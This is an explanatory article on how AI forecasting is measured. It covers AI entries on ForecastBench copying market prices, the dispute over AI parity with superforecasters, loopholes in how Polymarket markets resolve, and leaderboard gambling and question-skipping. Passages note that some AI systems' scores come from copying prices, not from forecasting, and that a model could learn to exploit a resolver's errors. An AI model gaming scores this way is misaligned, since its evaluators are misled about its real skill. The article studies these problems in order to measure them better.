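For the first two rows, ForecastBench ran its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Including the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs. The models did barely better than always forecasting 50% when they didn't have the price. They did much better when they had it but still fell short of the copier line, so their changes to the price made the forecasts worse on average.

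Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a bot that copies the price in the prompt, and 239 scored no better than one that copies a newer price. The 35 entries in between beat the first bot, but a bot could have matched their scores by looking up the newer price.

Dominus then tested a larger group of 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, by repeatedly resampling each entry's questions to see how much its average could vary by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

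The test compared entries with the price from the due date, although Dominus describes the 442 as having done worse than the price they were shown. The due-date price was more accurate than the one in the prompt, so an entry could have improved slightly on the price it saw and still be among the 442. The 527 may also include runs in which the models saw no price. The 204 of 273 is a fairer count of entries that failed to improve on what they were given, although it comes without a significance test.

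Two entries, Cassi and the superforecaster median, came close to beating the market. Tested individually, without the correction, they had p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that this test is fair because other people had singled out both entries weeks earlier. That argument works for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start as its human standard. It is less convincing for Cassi, which people were discussing because it had done well on this same leaderboard. With hundreds of entries, one or two will look better than the market by luck.

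The analysis also can't show which entries copied the market price. Some anonymous entries near the top were very often within half a point of it, in one case on 67% of questions. They may have copied the price in the prompt, looked up a newer one, or reached the same number independently, which is easy when the price is 1%. Their developers haven't said what information their systems received. Only the paired runs show that the price changed the forecasts, and those runs cover just ForecastBench's own models.

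### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

These details matter because of a dispute that began in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considered this significant because market questions often call for judgment about one-off events, while AI systems have an advantage on questions that mostly require looking up data.

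"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak claim. The institute tested whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, so it couldn't rule out equal accuracy. A test on few questions will often miss a real difference, and half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on those 57 market questions. On market questions, Cassi led the superforecasters by about 0.005 in Brier score, while Dominus' 95% interval for each was about 0.034 wide. The institute listed overlapping intervals among its caveats and said the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also noted that its superforecasts dated from 2024 and that comparing them with newer AI forecasts gets less reliable over time.

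Later that month, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* to comparing steadily improving AI systems with a single round of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters in that round had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas the company has them work in teams, which earlier research found to be more accurate. Good Judgment also complained that the institute's July post didn't mention copying, so nobody could tell whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or copying market prices.

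The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute itself concedes that the human forecasts are old. That matters because the benchmark compares each forecaster with the prices of its own time. The superforecasters beat 2024 prices by 0.017, and Cassi beat more recent ones by 0.022. These margins are comparable only if prices were about as hard to beat in both periods. If traders had become more accurate by 2026, perhaps with the help of AI, the comparison would understate Cassi's skill.

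The published scores have added to the confusion because they change over time. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the best AI 75.8. By August the superforecasters had 75.6. Their forecasts hadn't changed, but the average error of market prices had risen as more questions resolved, and the benchmark adds that average to everyone's score. The superforecasters lost their lead because a better AI system entered, and anyone comparing their April score with Cassi's August score would be wrong about who was ahead.

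Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. It picks professional forecasters for their records on the site and has them answer some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them, although a bot could still look up a market elsewhere on the same event. The professionals see each other's forecasts and can discuss the questions, which answers part of Good Judgment's objection.

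As of May 2026, Metaculus had published four of these comparisons, and the professionals had led in all of them, by 8.9 to 20 points per question. In the spring 2026 tournament, their lead over the ten best bots shrank to 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, put it at 0.26 points. Neither of the last two leads was statistically significant. On yes/no questions, a 20-point lead means that the bots typically gave what actually happened a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% lower.

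In the summer, four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, down from nine in the spring. A combined forecast from all 274 bots did much worse than the professionals, trailing by about 12 points, so the near-tie applies only to the best systems.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, citing the institute's July post and the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both humans and bots. De Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he now thinks they are close, and notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in August.

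The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which could replace the 2024 forecasts. No results seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at the institute, was still citing the July comparison on 19 November. A new round would solve the problem of outdated human forecasts, but if entrants can see the market price again, the organisers will still have to work out how much of each score came from copying it.

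### Good forecasters use the price too

One defence of AI systems that rely on market prices is that good human forecasters do the same. The superforecasters in the 2024 round saw a price for every market question. One of them wrote in a rationale that Dominus quotes, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Starting from the market price is sound practice for a forecaster who has something to add. Suppose the market typically misses the true probability by 10 points, while a forecaster working alone typically misses by 15, and their errors are unrelated. The market's errors add 0.010 to its expected Brier score, and hers add 0.0225 to her own. If she averages the two forecasts, with a weight of about 70% on the market's and 30% on hers, the combined errors add only 0.007. She can therefore improve on the market's forecast even though she is less accurate than the market.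 But if her own estimate came from the price, averaging the two gains nothing.

In Murphy's backtest on ForecastBench's market questions, the market price alone scored 81.5 on the Brier Index. His AI agent scored 77.1 without the price and 84.2 with it, before any correction for calibration. Although the agent alone did worse than the market, it had found something the market missed. His full system, with calibration, scored 85.2. None of the four competing systems he tested, including an earlier version of Cassi, did significantly better or worse than the price.

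ForecastBench's baseline models depended on the price, while Murphy's agent mostly didn't. Without the price, the baseline models lost most of their advantage over always saying 50%. They achieved about 9% of the improvement in Brier score that copying the price would have given. Murphy's agent, which wasn't given the price either, achieved about 92%. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and his agent could search the web, where news reports sometimes mention the odds.

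Search will make it harder to test how much of a score comes from copying the crowd. The Financial Times backtested an AI system on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, and Good Judgment reports that the system matched the market but didn't beat it. According to its own explanation of one forecast, the system relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. That is a reasonable method for someone who just wants a probability, but it doesn't help someone who can already see the market and wants to know where it is wrong.

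Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when its superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market's forecast was in the low 90s. The cut came, but this is weak evidence of better judgment. Their Brier score was only 0.0064 better than that of a market at 92%, and a 100% forecast would have scored very badly if the Federal Reserve had not cut rates.

The 2026 Senate elections are a somewhat better example. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), its forecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, and Polymarket had 0.101. Those figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call, but the superforecasters would be ahead either way. About 0.011 of the 0.015 gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrats a better chance than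 the market did. They may have judged each state well, or made one good call about the national mood that improved all three forecasts.

### Scoring only the improvement

If everyone starts from the market price, an organiser could give it to all entrants and score only how much they improve on it. Anyone who copied the price would then score zero, and the leaderboard would show who had added anything. For this reason, Dominus recommends that ForecastBench publish the score a copier would get.

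But subtracting the market's score doesn't change who wins. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, points out that when all forecasters answer the same questions,

average improvement = market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

and the market's score is the same for everybody. The forecaster with the best Brier score therefore also has the largest improvement. In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the market scored 0.069 and the best of 130 model setups scored 0.100, so every setup had a negative improvement. The winner was a version of GPT-4o that had the price in its prompt, as did 14 of the top 15. A program that simply returned the price would have beaten them all with a score of zero.

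That ranking isn't unfair, because a forecaster who moves away from a good price and makes it worse does harm that the program doesn't. To stop copying from winning, an organiser could pay prizes only to forecasters who improve on the price, but then nobody would have won that round. However, this score penalizes a forecaster who knows something useful but exaggerates it, so she may rank below a copier who knows nothing.

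Vaticinus Research, whose members develop forecasting systems themselves, proposes a different measure for such cases. An analyst fits one formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the forecast, then measures how much better the second does on the logarithmic score. A pure copier gets zero, because her forecast adds no information to the price. A forecaster who exaggerates can still get credit, because fitting the second formula discounts her forecasts. For that reason, Vaticinus Research recommends reporting the measure alongside the Brier score, not in place of it.

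Over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the measure averaged 0.0012 for the models that ForecastBench runs itself, which means that adding their forecasts to the price raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. For 23 superforecasters in the July 2024 round, the measure was 0.091, or about 10%. The models' figure didn't rise over the two years, even though the newer models were much more capable.

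Some of the superforecasters' advantage may come from fresher news. Vaticinus Research appears to use the market price from ten days before the forecasts were due, and the superforecaster median beat that price by 0.044 in Brier score. Dominus puts the lead at 0.017 against the price on the due date, on almost the same questions. So more than half of the superforecasters' lead over the older price may come from information that traders also picked up during those ten days. Most of the models had no access to news, so they couldn't have picked it up.

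The measure is also too noisy to rank individual forecasters. When Vaticinus Research split the questions in half and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. An organiser could use the measure to show that a large group of models adds little, but not to choose a prize winner.

Outside teams' systems, many of which do their own research, averaged 0.0040. This was higher than the average for the benchmark's own models, but the difference depends heavily on one good round. Murphy's experiments better support the idea that research lets an AI system add information to the market price. When he removed his agent's web search and gave it no price, its score on market questions fell from 77.1 to 68.7.

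## How do loopholes in resolution wording reward something other than foresight?

The recorded answer to a question usually matches what happened, but it depends on the resolution criteria and on whoever applies them. When the answer and the event differ, a forecaster who anticipated how the wording would be applied can outscore one who predicted the event correctly.

This happened to people who bet on Polymarket about whether Strategy, a company known for its large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million in the last six days of May, but disclosed the sale only on 1 June, in a regulatory filing. That day, Polymarket added a note to the market page that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who settle disputed Polymarket markets by vote, then chose "no" with 98.6% of the voting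 power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Unlock Blockchain put the market's trading volume at more than $80 million.

Galaxy Research, which analyses crypto markets, complained that traders had "correctly predicted the future" and that Polymarket was about to tell them they were wrong. The complaint is fair for anyone who had bet on a sale in April, but less so for the trader who placed large "yes" bets on 1 June and says he lost $500,000. The sale had already happened by then, so he was betting on how the resolver would treat a late filing.

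### Where the wording misses the event

Undefined words cause many of these loopholes. In February 2026, traders argued over whether the rapper Cardi B's dancing onstage at the Super Bowl was a "performance". Polymarket decided it was, while Kalshi avoided the question and in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). Traders who had made the same prediction therefore got different results depending on which site they used.

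A contract that relies on a narrow source can also resolve wrongly. In early December 2026, Polymarket had an unsettled dispute over a contract that depends on activity in bitcoin wallets the analytics firm Arkham labels as belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified inventor (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*). If Satoshi spent coins from a wallet that Arkham had missed, the spending wouldn't count, but a stranger's payment from a mislabelled wallet might.

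When no source reports an event, the resolver has to decide whether that means it didn't happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would have heard, so a lack of reports is good evidence for "no". Bosse and colleagues contrast this with one of their AI-written questions, which asked whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable by the end of 2025. Such a tender could appear on an official website without any news coverage, but a resolver who searches the news and finds no mention of it will still tend to answer "no".

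### A likely event with a low forecast

Suppose a flooded mine is due to restart in mid-March. A forecaster who has followed the repairs gives it a 90% chance of running by the end of the month. The question is whether the mine will restart by 31 March, but it resolves "yes" only if the mines inspectorate's public register lists the mine as operating at midnight that day. The inspectorate usually takes several weeks to update its register, so even if the mine restarts on time, there is only a 15% chance that the register will show it by the deadline.

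The chance of "yes" is therefore 0.90 × 0.15, or 13.5%. Here is how three forecasters can expect to score:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the mine and has read the criteria | 13.5% | 0.117 |
| Thinks a restart is 50% likely and has read the criteria | 7.5% | 0.120 |
| Knows the mine and has read only the title | 90% | 0.702 |

Knowing about the repairs improves the expected score by less than 0.004, while reading the criteria improves it by 0.585. The question mostly tests whether forecasters know how slowly the inspectorate does its paperwork, even though it appears to be about a mine. The 13.5% forecast is correct, but anyone who sees it beside the question's title will conclude that the mine will probably stay shut.

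### A suit, an invasion and a permanent peace

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's wartime president, usually appears in military-style clothes. In May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether he would wear a suit before July. It would resolve "yes" if a photograph or video showed him in one between 22 May and 30 June, US Eastern Time. (Kyiv is seven hours ahead, so a suit that he put on there at 6 a.m. on 1 July would still have counted as "before July".)

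On 24 June, Zelenskyy wore a jacket and trousers that seemed to be made of the same cloth to a NATO event. The BBC called the outfit a black suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. More than $160 million depended on the definition, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. Polymarket's market on whether he wore a suit first resolved "yes", but traders disputed this and UMA's voters changed it to "no".

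The Venezuelan dispute was over the purpose of a military raid. In January 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas that killed 75 people. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’* puts the size of Polymarket's market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela at $10.5 million. Quartz reported that the contract required a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". President Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country, but Polymarket ruled that this statement alone didn't make a mission to capture one man an invasion. DeFi Rate reported the outcome as a "no", while Quartz described the bets as unresolved.

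That reading of the contract is defensible, since the troops took Maduro and left. But a trader who had foreseen American soldiers fighting in the capital, which few people did, earned nothing for it on this market and did worse than one who bet "no" out of habit.

The largest of the three disputes concerned a "permanent peace deal" between the United States and Iran, with separate markets for different deadlines. By 15 June 2026 these had attracted more than $345 million of trading, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). Trading totals count a share each time it changes hands, so bettors stood to win or lose less. To count, an agreement had to signal a lasting end to hostilities and could not be explicitly temporary. The two governments then produced a memorandum that both sides of the bet could cite. It declared a "permanent end of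 military operations" but also committed the governments to reach a final agreement within 60 days, as Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports.

The market with a 15 June deadline, which alone had $177 million in trading, also raised a question of timing. It required either a signature or confirmation by both governments. Trump wrote on 14 June that the deal was complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed it, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). But Trump signed it only on 17 June, and said that day that the United States might resume bombing if he didn't like the result. UMA's voters chose "yes". Ynetnews later described continued attacks by both sides, so a forecaster who bet "no" because they expected the fighting to continue lost the bet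 despite being right about the war.

### Who decides

On Polymarket, anyone can propose an answer by putting up a bond, which Cryptonewz (2025) gives as $750. Others then have several hours to challenge it. If the dispute goes to UMA, token holders vote over two or three days, with one vote per token. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners.

The forfeits reward voting with the majority, whatever the majority's view, though they are meant to encourage honest votes. A token holder who believes Zelensky wore a suit but expects the biggest holders to vote "no" has a financial reason to vote "no" too.

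The biggest holders have a great deal of power. Before the Iran vote, Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that nine of them controlled half the voting power. Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300 on the market, analysed the vote afterwards and found that 565 people had taken part and that the seven largest holders had 50.3% of the votes. All seven voted "yes", but Ynetnews's conclusion that they effectively decided the matter is probably too simple. The Block put support for "yes" at more than 99% while voting was still open. If that held, "yes" would have won about 98% of the votes from everyone else. However, the smaller holders may have voted "yes" because they expected the large ones to.

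Polymarket can also influence how a market resolves. One trader argued that UMA's voters had no choice in the Strategy case, because Polymarket's note of 1 June had become part of the rules. A year earlier, in March 2025, UMA's voters had decided that Ukraine and the United States had reached a deal, although nobody had confirmed one. Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved too soon, according to Cryptonewz, but it let the result stand and refused refunds.

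Kalshi settles its own markets without such a vote, as it did with the Super Bowl refunds. Metaculus' administrators have no bets on the site to protect when they resolve questions.

### Reading the rules, predicting the resolver and changing the answer

Anyone who submits a forecast should read the question carefully. This isn't a shortcut, because it still helps when the rules change. A forecaster who notices that the mine question depends on a register will also notice when the next organiser accepts news reports, and she will raise her forecast.

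Skill at predicting a particular resolver transfers less well to other questions. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* points out that UMA's voters had settled an earlier version of the Zelensky market in May and decided that a similar outfit was not a suit. A trader who knew this had a good reason to bet "no" in June. Looking up that decision is sensible research for someone with money at risk, but it yields knowledge about UMA's voters that would have been useless with a resolver who followed the BBC.

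If a word in the resolution criteria could reasonably mean two things, every honest probability has to include a guess about which meaning the resolver will choose. One bettor in the Iran market lost 100,000 shekels on such a guess. He told an Israeli newspaper that he could have sold in time to save 80% of his money, but held on because he thought Polymarket would never let the market close as "yes".

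Some people can bring about the outcome they bet on instead of predicting it. Manifold encourages this for personal goals. Its suggested uses, which Paleka and colleagues reproduce, include betting "yes" on your own goal and letting others bet "no" to motivate you. This is harmless when everyone knows the purpose, but it is a bigger problem when an outcome is easy to bring about and the bets on it are large. Strategy's sale of $2.5 million in bitcoin, for example, was small compared with the trading on whether it would sell. The Block reports no sign that anybody at the company placed a bet, but a person who could order, delay or announce such a sale would not have needed to forecast anything.

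Bettors can sometimes influence a market's ruling more easily than the event itself. Aganihu, who had lost money, linked at least three crypto wallets that had bet "yes" on the Iran deal to "yes" votes on UMA, which cannot stop bettors from voting on their own markets. The evidence only links wallets, and three wallets would not have changed the result. Still, an accurate record on such a market could come from good forecasting or from holding enough tokens to sway the vote, and the score alone would not show which.

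### When the resolver is simply wrong

Resolvers also make mistakes when the criteria are clear. Bosse and colleagues used three Google Gemini 3 Pro agents with web access to resolve each of their 1,499 questions. A fourth agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, settled the 131 questions on which the three disagreed. An expert forecaster resolved a random 100 questions by hand and found four errors: one false "yes", one false "no", and two answers to questions that should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

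One mistake outside that count shows how errors can favor one side. The question was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as proof that nothing had happened. To check, they would have needed to use the office's database, and most agents struggle with search forms, pages that load on a click and long PDF documents.

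A forecaster can improve her score by allowing for a resolver's mistakes. If the resolver misses 30% of the obscure events that happen, an obscure event with a 50% chance of happening has only a 35% chance of being recorded as a "yes". Forecasting 35% then gives her the best expected score, even though the event still has a 50% chance of happening. A language model trained on this resolver's answers could learn to make the same adjustment without anyone telling it why.

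### Why forecasters avoid 0% and 100%

Random errors do the most damage to confident forecasts. Suppose a resolver flips 2% of answers, and a set contains 100 questions about events that are practically impossible. About two will resolve "yes". On the logarithmic score, a forecaster who always says 0.1% gets an average penalty of 0.139, while one who never goes below 3.8% gets 0.103. Without the errors, their penalties would have been 0.001 and 0.039, so the cautious forecaster would have done worse.

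Paleka and colleagues derive the best cap for a simple case. They assume that the resolver flips every answer with the same probability e, whether it should have been "yes" or "no", and that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and who changes only the extreme ones, should then stay at least this far from 0 and 1:

t = 2e / (1 + 2e)

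Capping replaces every forecast below t with t, and the best single forecast for a group of questions is the share that resolves "yes". The true probabilities for the questions with forecasts below t average t/2, so after the flips the share of "yes" answers is e + (1 − 2e)t/2. Setting that equal to t gives the formula. The cap is 3.8% at an error rate of 2%, and it ranges from 2.0% to 9.1% for the error rates of 1% to 5% that Paleka and colleagues cite for an earlier system that resolved questions by web search.

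Under these assumptions, with 2% errors, the cap lowers the average penalty only from 0.5200 to 0.5192, because evenly spread probabilities are seldom close to 0 or 1. The cap would help more on a set with many near-certain events.

A forecaster who knows the error rate e can do better than a cap by adjusting every forecast to e + (1 − 2e)p, where p is the true probability. With a 2% error rate, 0% becomes 2% and 90% becomes 88.4%. Paleka and colleagues say the errors make the score no longer strictly proper. That is right if the forecaster is supposed to report the chance of the event, but the score still rewards an honest probability of the recorded answer.

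In Metaculus' autumn 2025 survey of forecasting bot developers, 38% of the prize winners capped their bots' forecasts. The share was 47% among the top 15 (about seven developers) and 29% among the other winners (about four). Among all winners, capping correlated with score at 0.48.

Metaculus suggests that a cap protects a bot from its own mistakes, such as misreading a question, inventing a fact or relying on old news, and these may matter more than resolver errors. One such mistake at extreme confidence can wipe out a season's gains, while a correct forecast of 99.9% scores barely higher than a correct 97%. Several developers had seen their bots mistake an open question for a resolved one and submit a near-certain answer. Careful developers may also be more likely to add a cap, and might have done well without it.

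A capped forecast is a poor guide to rare events. Someone deciding whether to insure against a dam failure needs to know whether the risk is 3% or 0.01%, and a bot that never forecasts below 3% can't distinguish between the two.

### Writing questions that resolve as intended

Most of these problems are easiest to fix before a question opens. Bosse and colleagues built an AI system whose agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, after researching each topic on the web. Without that research, the models had invented sources and proposed questions about plans that had already changed, such as a space mission that had been postponed to the following year. Separate agents then rated each question on its quality, its ambiguity and whether another agent would be able to resolve it. The system kept only questions with top marks on all three, and removing duplicates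 left 1,499, about one in nine.

Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the remaining questions, accepting 75%, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Based on the hand-checked sample of 100, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed to be annulled, which they compare with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus.

They conclude that their system matches or exceeds human question writers. "Matches" is the safer claim, because the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. Their questions also resolved within about three months. Some Metaculus questions stay open for years, so their sources have more time to disappear and their definitions have more time to go out of date.

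Two of the three questions that needed annulling relied on sources that didn't publish the required figures. Good Judgment describes the same weakness in its own trials, where AI systems wrote questions that depended on nonexistent data and had ambiguous criteria. The company has a commercial reason to stress this, but those two questions support its claim.

The third failed because a US government shutdown stopped the collection of data. A fallback clause can deal with that by naming a second source and annulling the question if the second source is missing too. For the flooded mine, the organiser could accept a company statement or a credible news report published by the end of April, as long as the restart itself happened by 31 March. If that raised the chance of registering a restart from 15% to 98%, the right forecast would rise from 13.5% to 88% and would depend mainly on whether the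 mine restarted.

When an organiser wants to ask about a report, the question's title can make that clear. One of the AI-written questions asks whether US Customs and Border Protection will "report" at least 800 pounds of fentanyl seized in November 2025. The word "report" makes it clear that a forecast on this question is about the agency's figure, not the amount that crossed the border.

Galaxy Research wants platforms to lock the criteria when a market opens. This would have prevented the note on Strategy's sale, but nobody writing criteria can foresee every case, and a strict lock would also rule out useful clarifications. The timing of a clarification matters more than whether the criteria are locked. If Polymarket had explained in early May that the disclosure had to come by the deadline, every trader could have taken it into account, but by 1 June the explanation decided who got paid.

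Annulling a question is often better than forcing an answer onto it, but a forecaster who saw the event coming then loses credit for it. Unusual events are most likely to fit the wording poorly, so a resolver who annuls freely may remove from scoring the turning points that best separate good forecasters from people who always predict no change.

Using several resolvers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three resolvers each got 5% of answers wrong independently, the majority would be wrong 0.7% of the time. Copies of one model do much worse than that. Two of the three Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed with each other on 70 questions. Each disagreed with the third, which had a different prompt, on about 100. None of the three would have annulled any questions, so a vote among them could not have caught the ones that needed annulling. The Opus tiebreaker made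 all five annulments in the full set.

The models also differed in how they checked answers. One question asked whether the US transportation department would list any new road-safety grants on its website between mid-October and the end of December. Gemini found a "last updated" date in that period on the current page and checked no further. Opus either looked up archived copies of the page or, with a different prompt, recognized that it couldn't verify the answer.

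Human checking took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, checking all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours, and checking the 131 on which the Gemini agents disagreed would take about 28. Checking only the disputed questions would miss every case in which all three agents made the same mistake.

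## How can a forecaster top a leaderboard by gambling or choosing its questions?

A leaderboard can rank the wrong forecaster first even when its questions are sound and its answers are correct. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets her best score on average by reporting what she believes. But a contest with a single prize rewards only first place, and she can often improve her chance of winning by accepting a worse score on average.

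*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one question. One believes the event has an 80% chance, and her rival says 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she wins whenever it does happen, so her chance of winning rises to 80%. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.18, but that doesn't matter to her if only the winner is rewarded.

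Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for picking a single winner, whatever score it uses, can't always make honesty strictly the best choice unless it involves chance. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but there are only finitely many possible winners, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one.

To exploit this, a forecaster has to guess what her rivals will predict. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 college basketball contest on the data-science site Kaggle, built one model of the games and another of his competitors' entries. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

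### The hidden coin

Gambling pays best when many questions depend on the same unknown. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. Somebody secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, every later flip in the contest has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, every later flip has a two-thirds chance of tails. Nobody sees the first flip, so the honest forecast for each later one is 50%. Two gamblers instead pretend to know how the hidden coin landed. These are the expected logarithmic scores per flip, where closer to zero is better:

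| Forecast of heads | Hidden coin landed heads | Hidden coin landed tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score across the two worlds but ranks second in each. Over 100 flips, she comes first only about 4% of the time, when heads and tails come out nearly even. Otherwise one of the gamblers wins. The winner will usually look well calibrated too, because about 67% of the events that gambler gave a 67% chance happened. The honest forecaster will look miscalibrated because she gave the same events a 50% chance.

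A national election can affect the answers to many forecasting questions at once. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that in September 2024 forecasts American politics and economics for 2025, including whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. Suppose the election is a toss-up, and each question has an 80% chance of "yes" if one party wins and 20% if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who treats one party's victory as certain gets 0.16 if that party wins and 0.52 if it loses, an average of 0.34.

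Such a bet can happen without any developer planning it. If two models lean toward different parties, one of them will probably beat an honest rival, and a company that deploys the top scorer will choose the model whose lean happened to match the results.

### Gamblers who said so

In the 2022 contest described in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023), 508 people forecast 71 questions. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, said afterwards, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". He looked for outcomes that were reasonably likely but few competitors would predict. He thought the others were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation, share prices and cryptocurrencies. So he gave the related outcomes higher probabilities than he would have if he had judged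 each one separately.

Kupyn believes he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia hadn't invaded. He showed some judgment in seeing that others were underestimating the chance of an invasion, but we can't tell from his score how much of his success came from that judgment and how much from the extra risk he took. The eighth-place entrant had announced in his pseudonym that he was being overconfident on purpose, because he cared only about his chance of doing very well.

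Gambling can improve a forecaster's chance of ranking near the top even when the questions are unrelated. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated 10,000 tournaments of ten yes/no questions. Some skilled forecasters reported honestly, while others took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. These gamblers reached the top five more often than any other group. The honest skilled forecasters reached it least often, behind even the unskilled forecasters, whose larger errors sometimes happened to be in the right direction.

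Taking as much risk as possible lowers a forecaster's chance of winning, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out. On 20 fair coin flips, a forecaster who says 0% or 100% every time needs at least 16 right to beat an opponent who always says 50%, which happens 0.6% of the time. If she gambles on one flip and says 50% for the rest, she beats that opponent half the time. In a large field she may need to gamble on more flips, because she also has to beat the other gamblers.

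Adding questions helps the honest forecaster as long as the questions are independent. In another of Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities gained much less from distorting a single forecast once the tournament had about ten questions. Adding questions doesn't help if they all depend on the same election, and in the coin example it makes the honest forecaster's defeat more certain.

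### Skipping the hard questions

A forecaster can also improve her average by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose a tournament has 60 questions with a 5% chance of "yes" and 40 with a 40% chance. An expert who knows these chances exactly expects a Brier score of 0.0475 on the first kind and 0.24 on the second, for an average of 0.1245. A less skilled rival who forecasts 10% on every question of the first kind and skips the rest expects a score of 0.05, which ranks her far above the expert.

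The expert would also do better by skipping questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p) should avoid every question with a true probability between p and 1 − p, even if she knows that probability. With an average of 0.1245, she should skip questions with true probabilities between about 15% and 85%. Any forecast between about 35% and 65% would worsen her average whatever the outcome. For example, a forecast of 40% scores 0.16 even if the event doesn't occur.

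One of the third-place winners in the 2022 contest said he had skipped every question on which he expected to do no better than average. The organisers filled each blank with the forecast of Scott Alexander, the blog's author, who had entered first and finished in the 54th percentile. Skipping a question therefore gave an entrant a roughly average competitor's forecast, which helped wherever his own would have been worse.

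ForecastBench fills missing forecasts with 50%, according to Dominus, and lists only models that answered at least 95% of the questions. Skipping a question is therefore the same as answering 50%, which can't improve the expected score of a forecaster who has a better estimate. The drawback is that the leaderboard leaves out specialists, such as a system that forecasts only elections and does it well.

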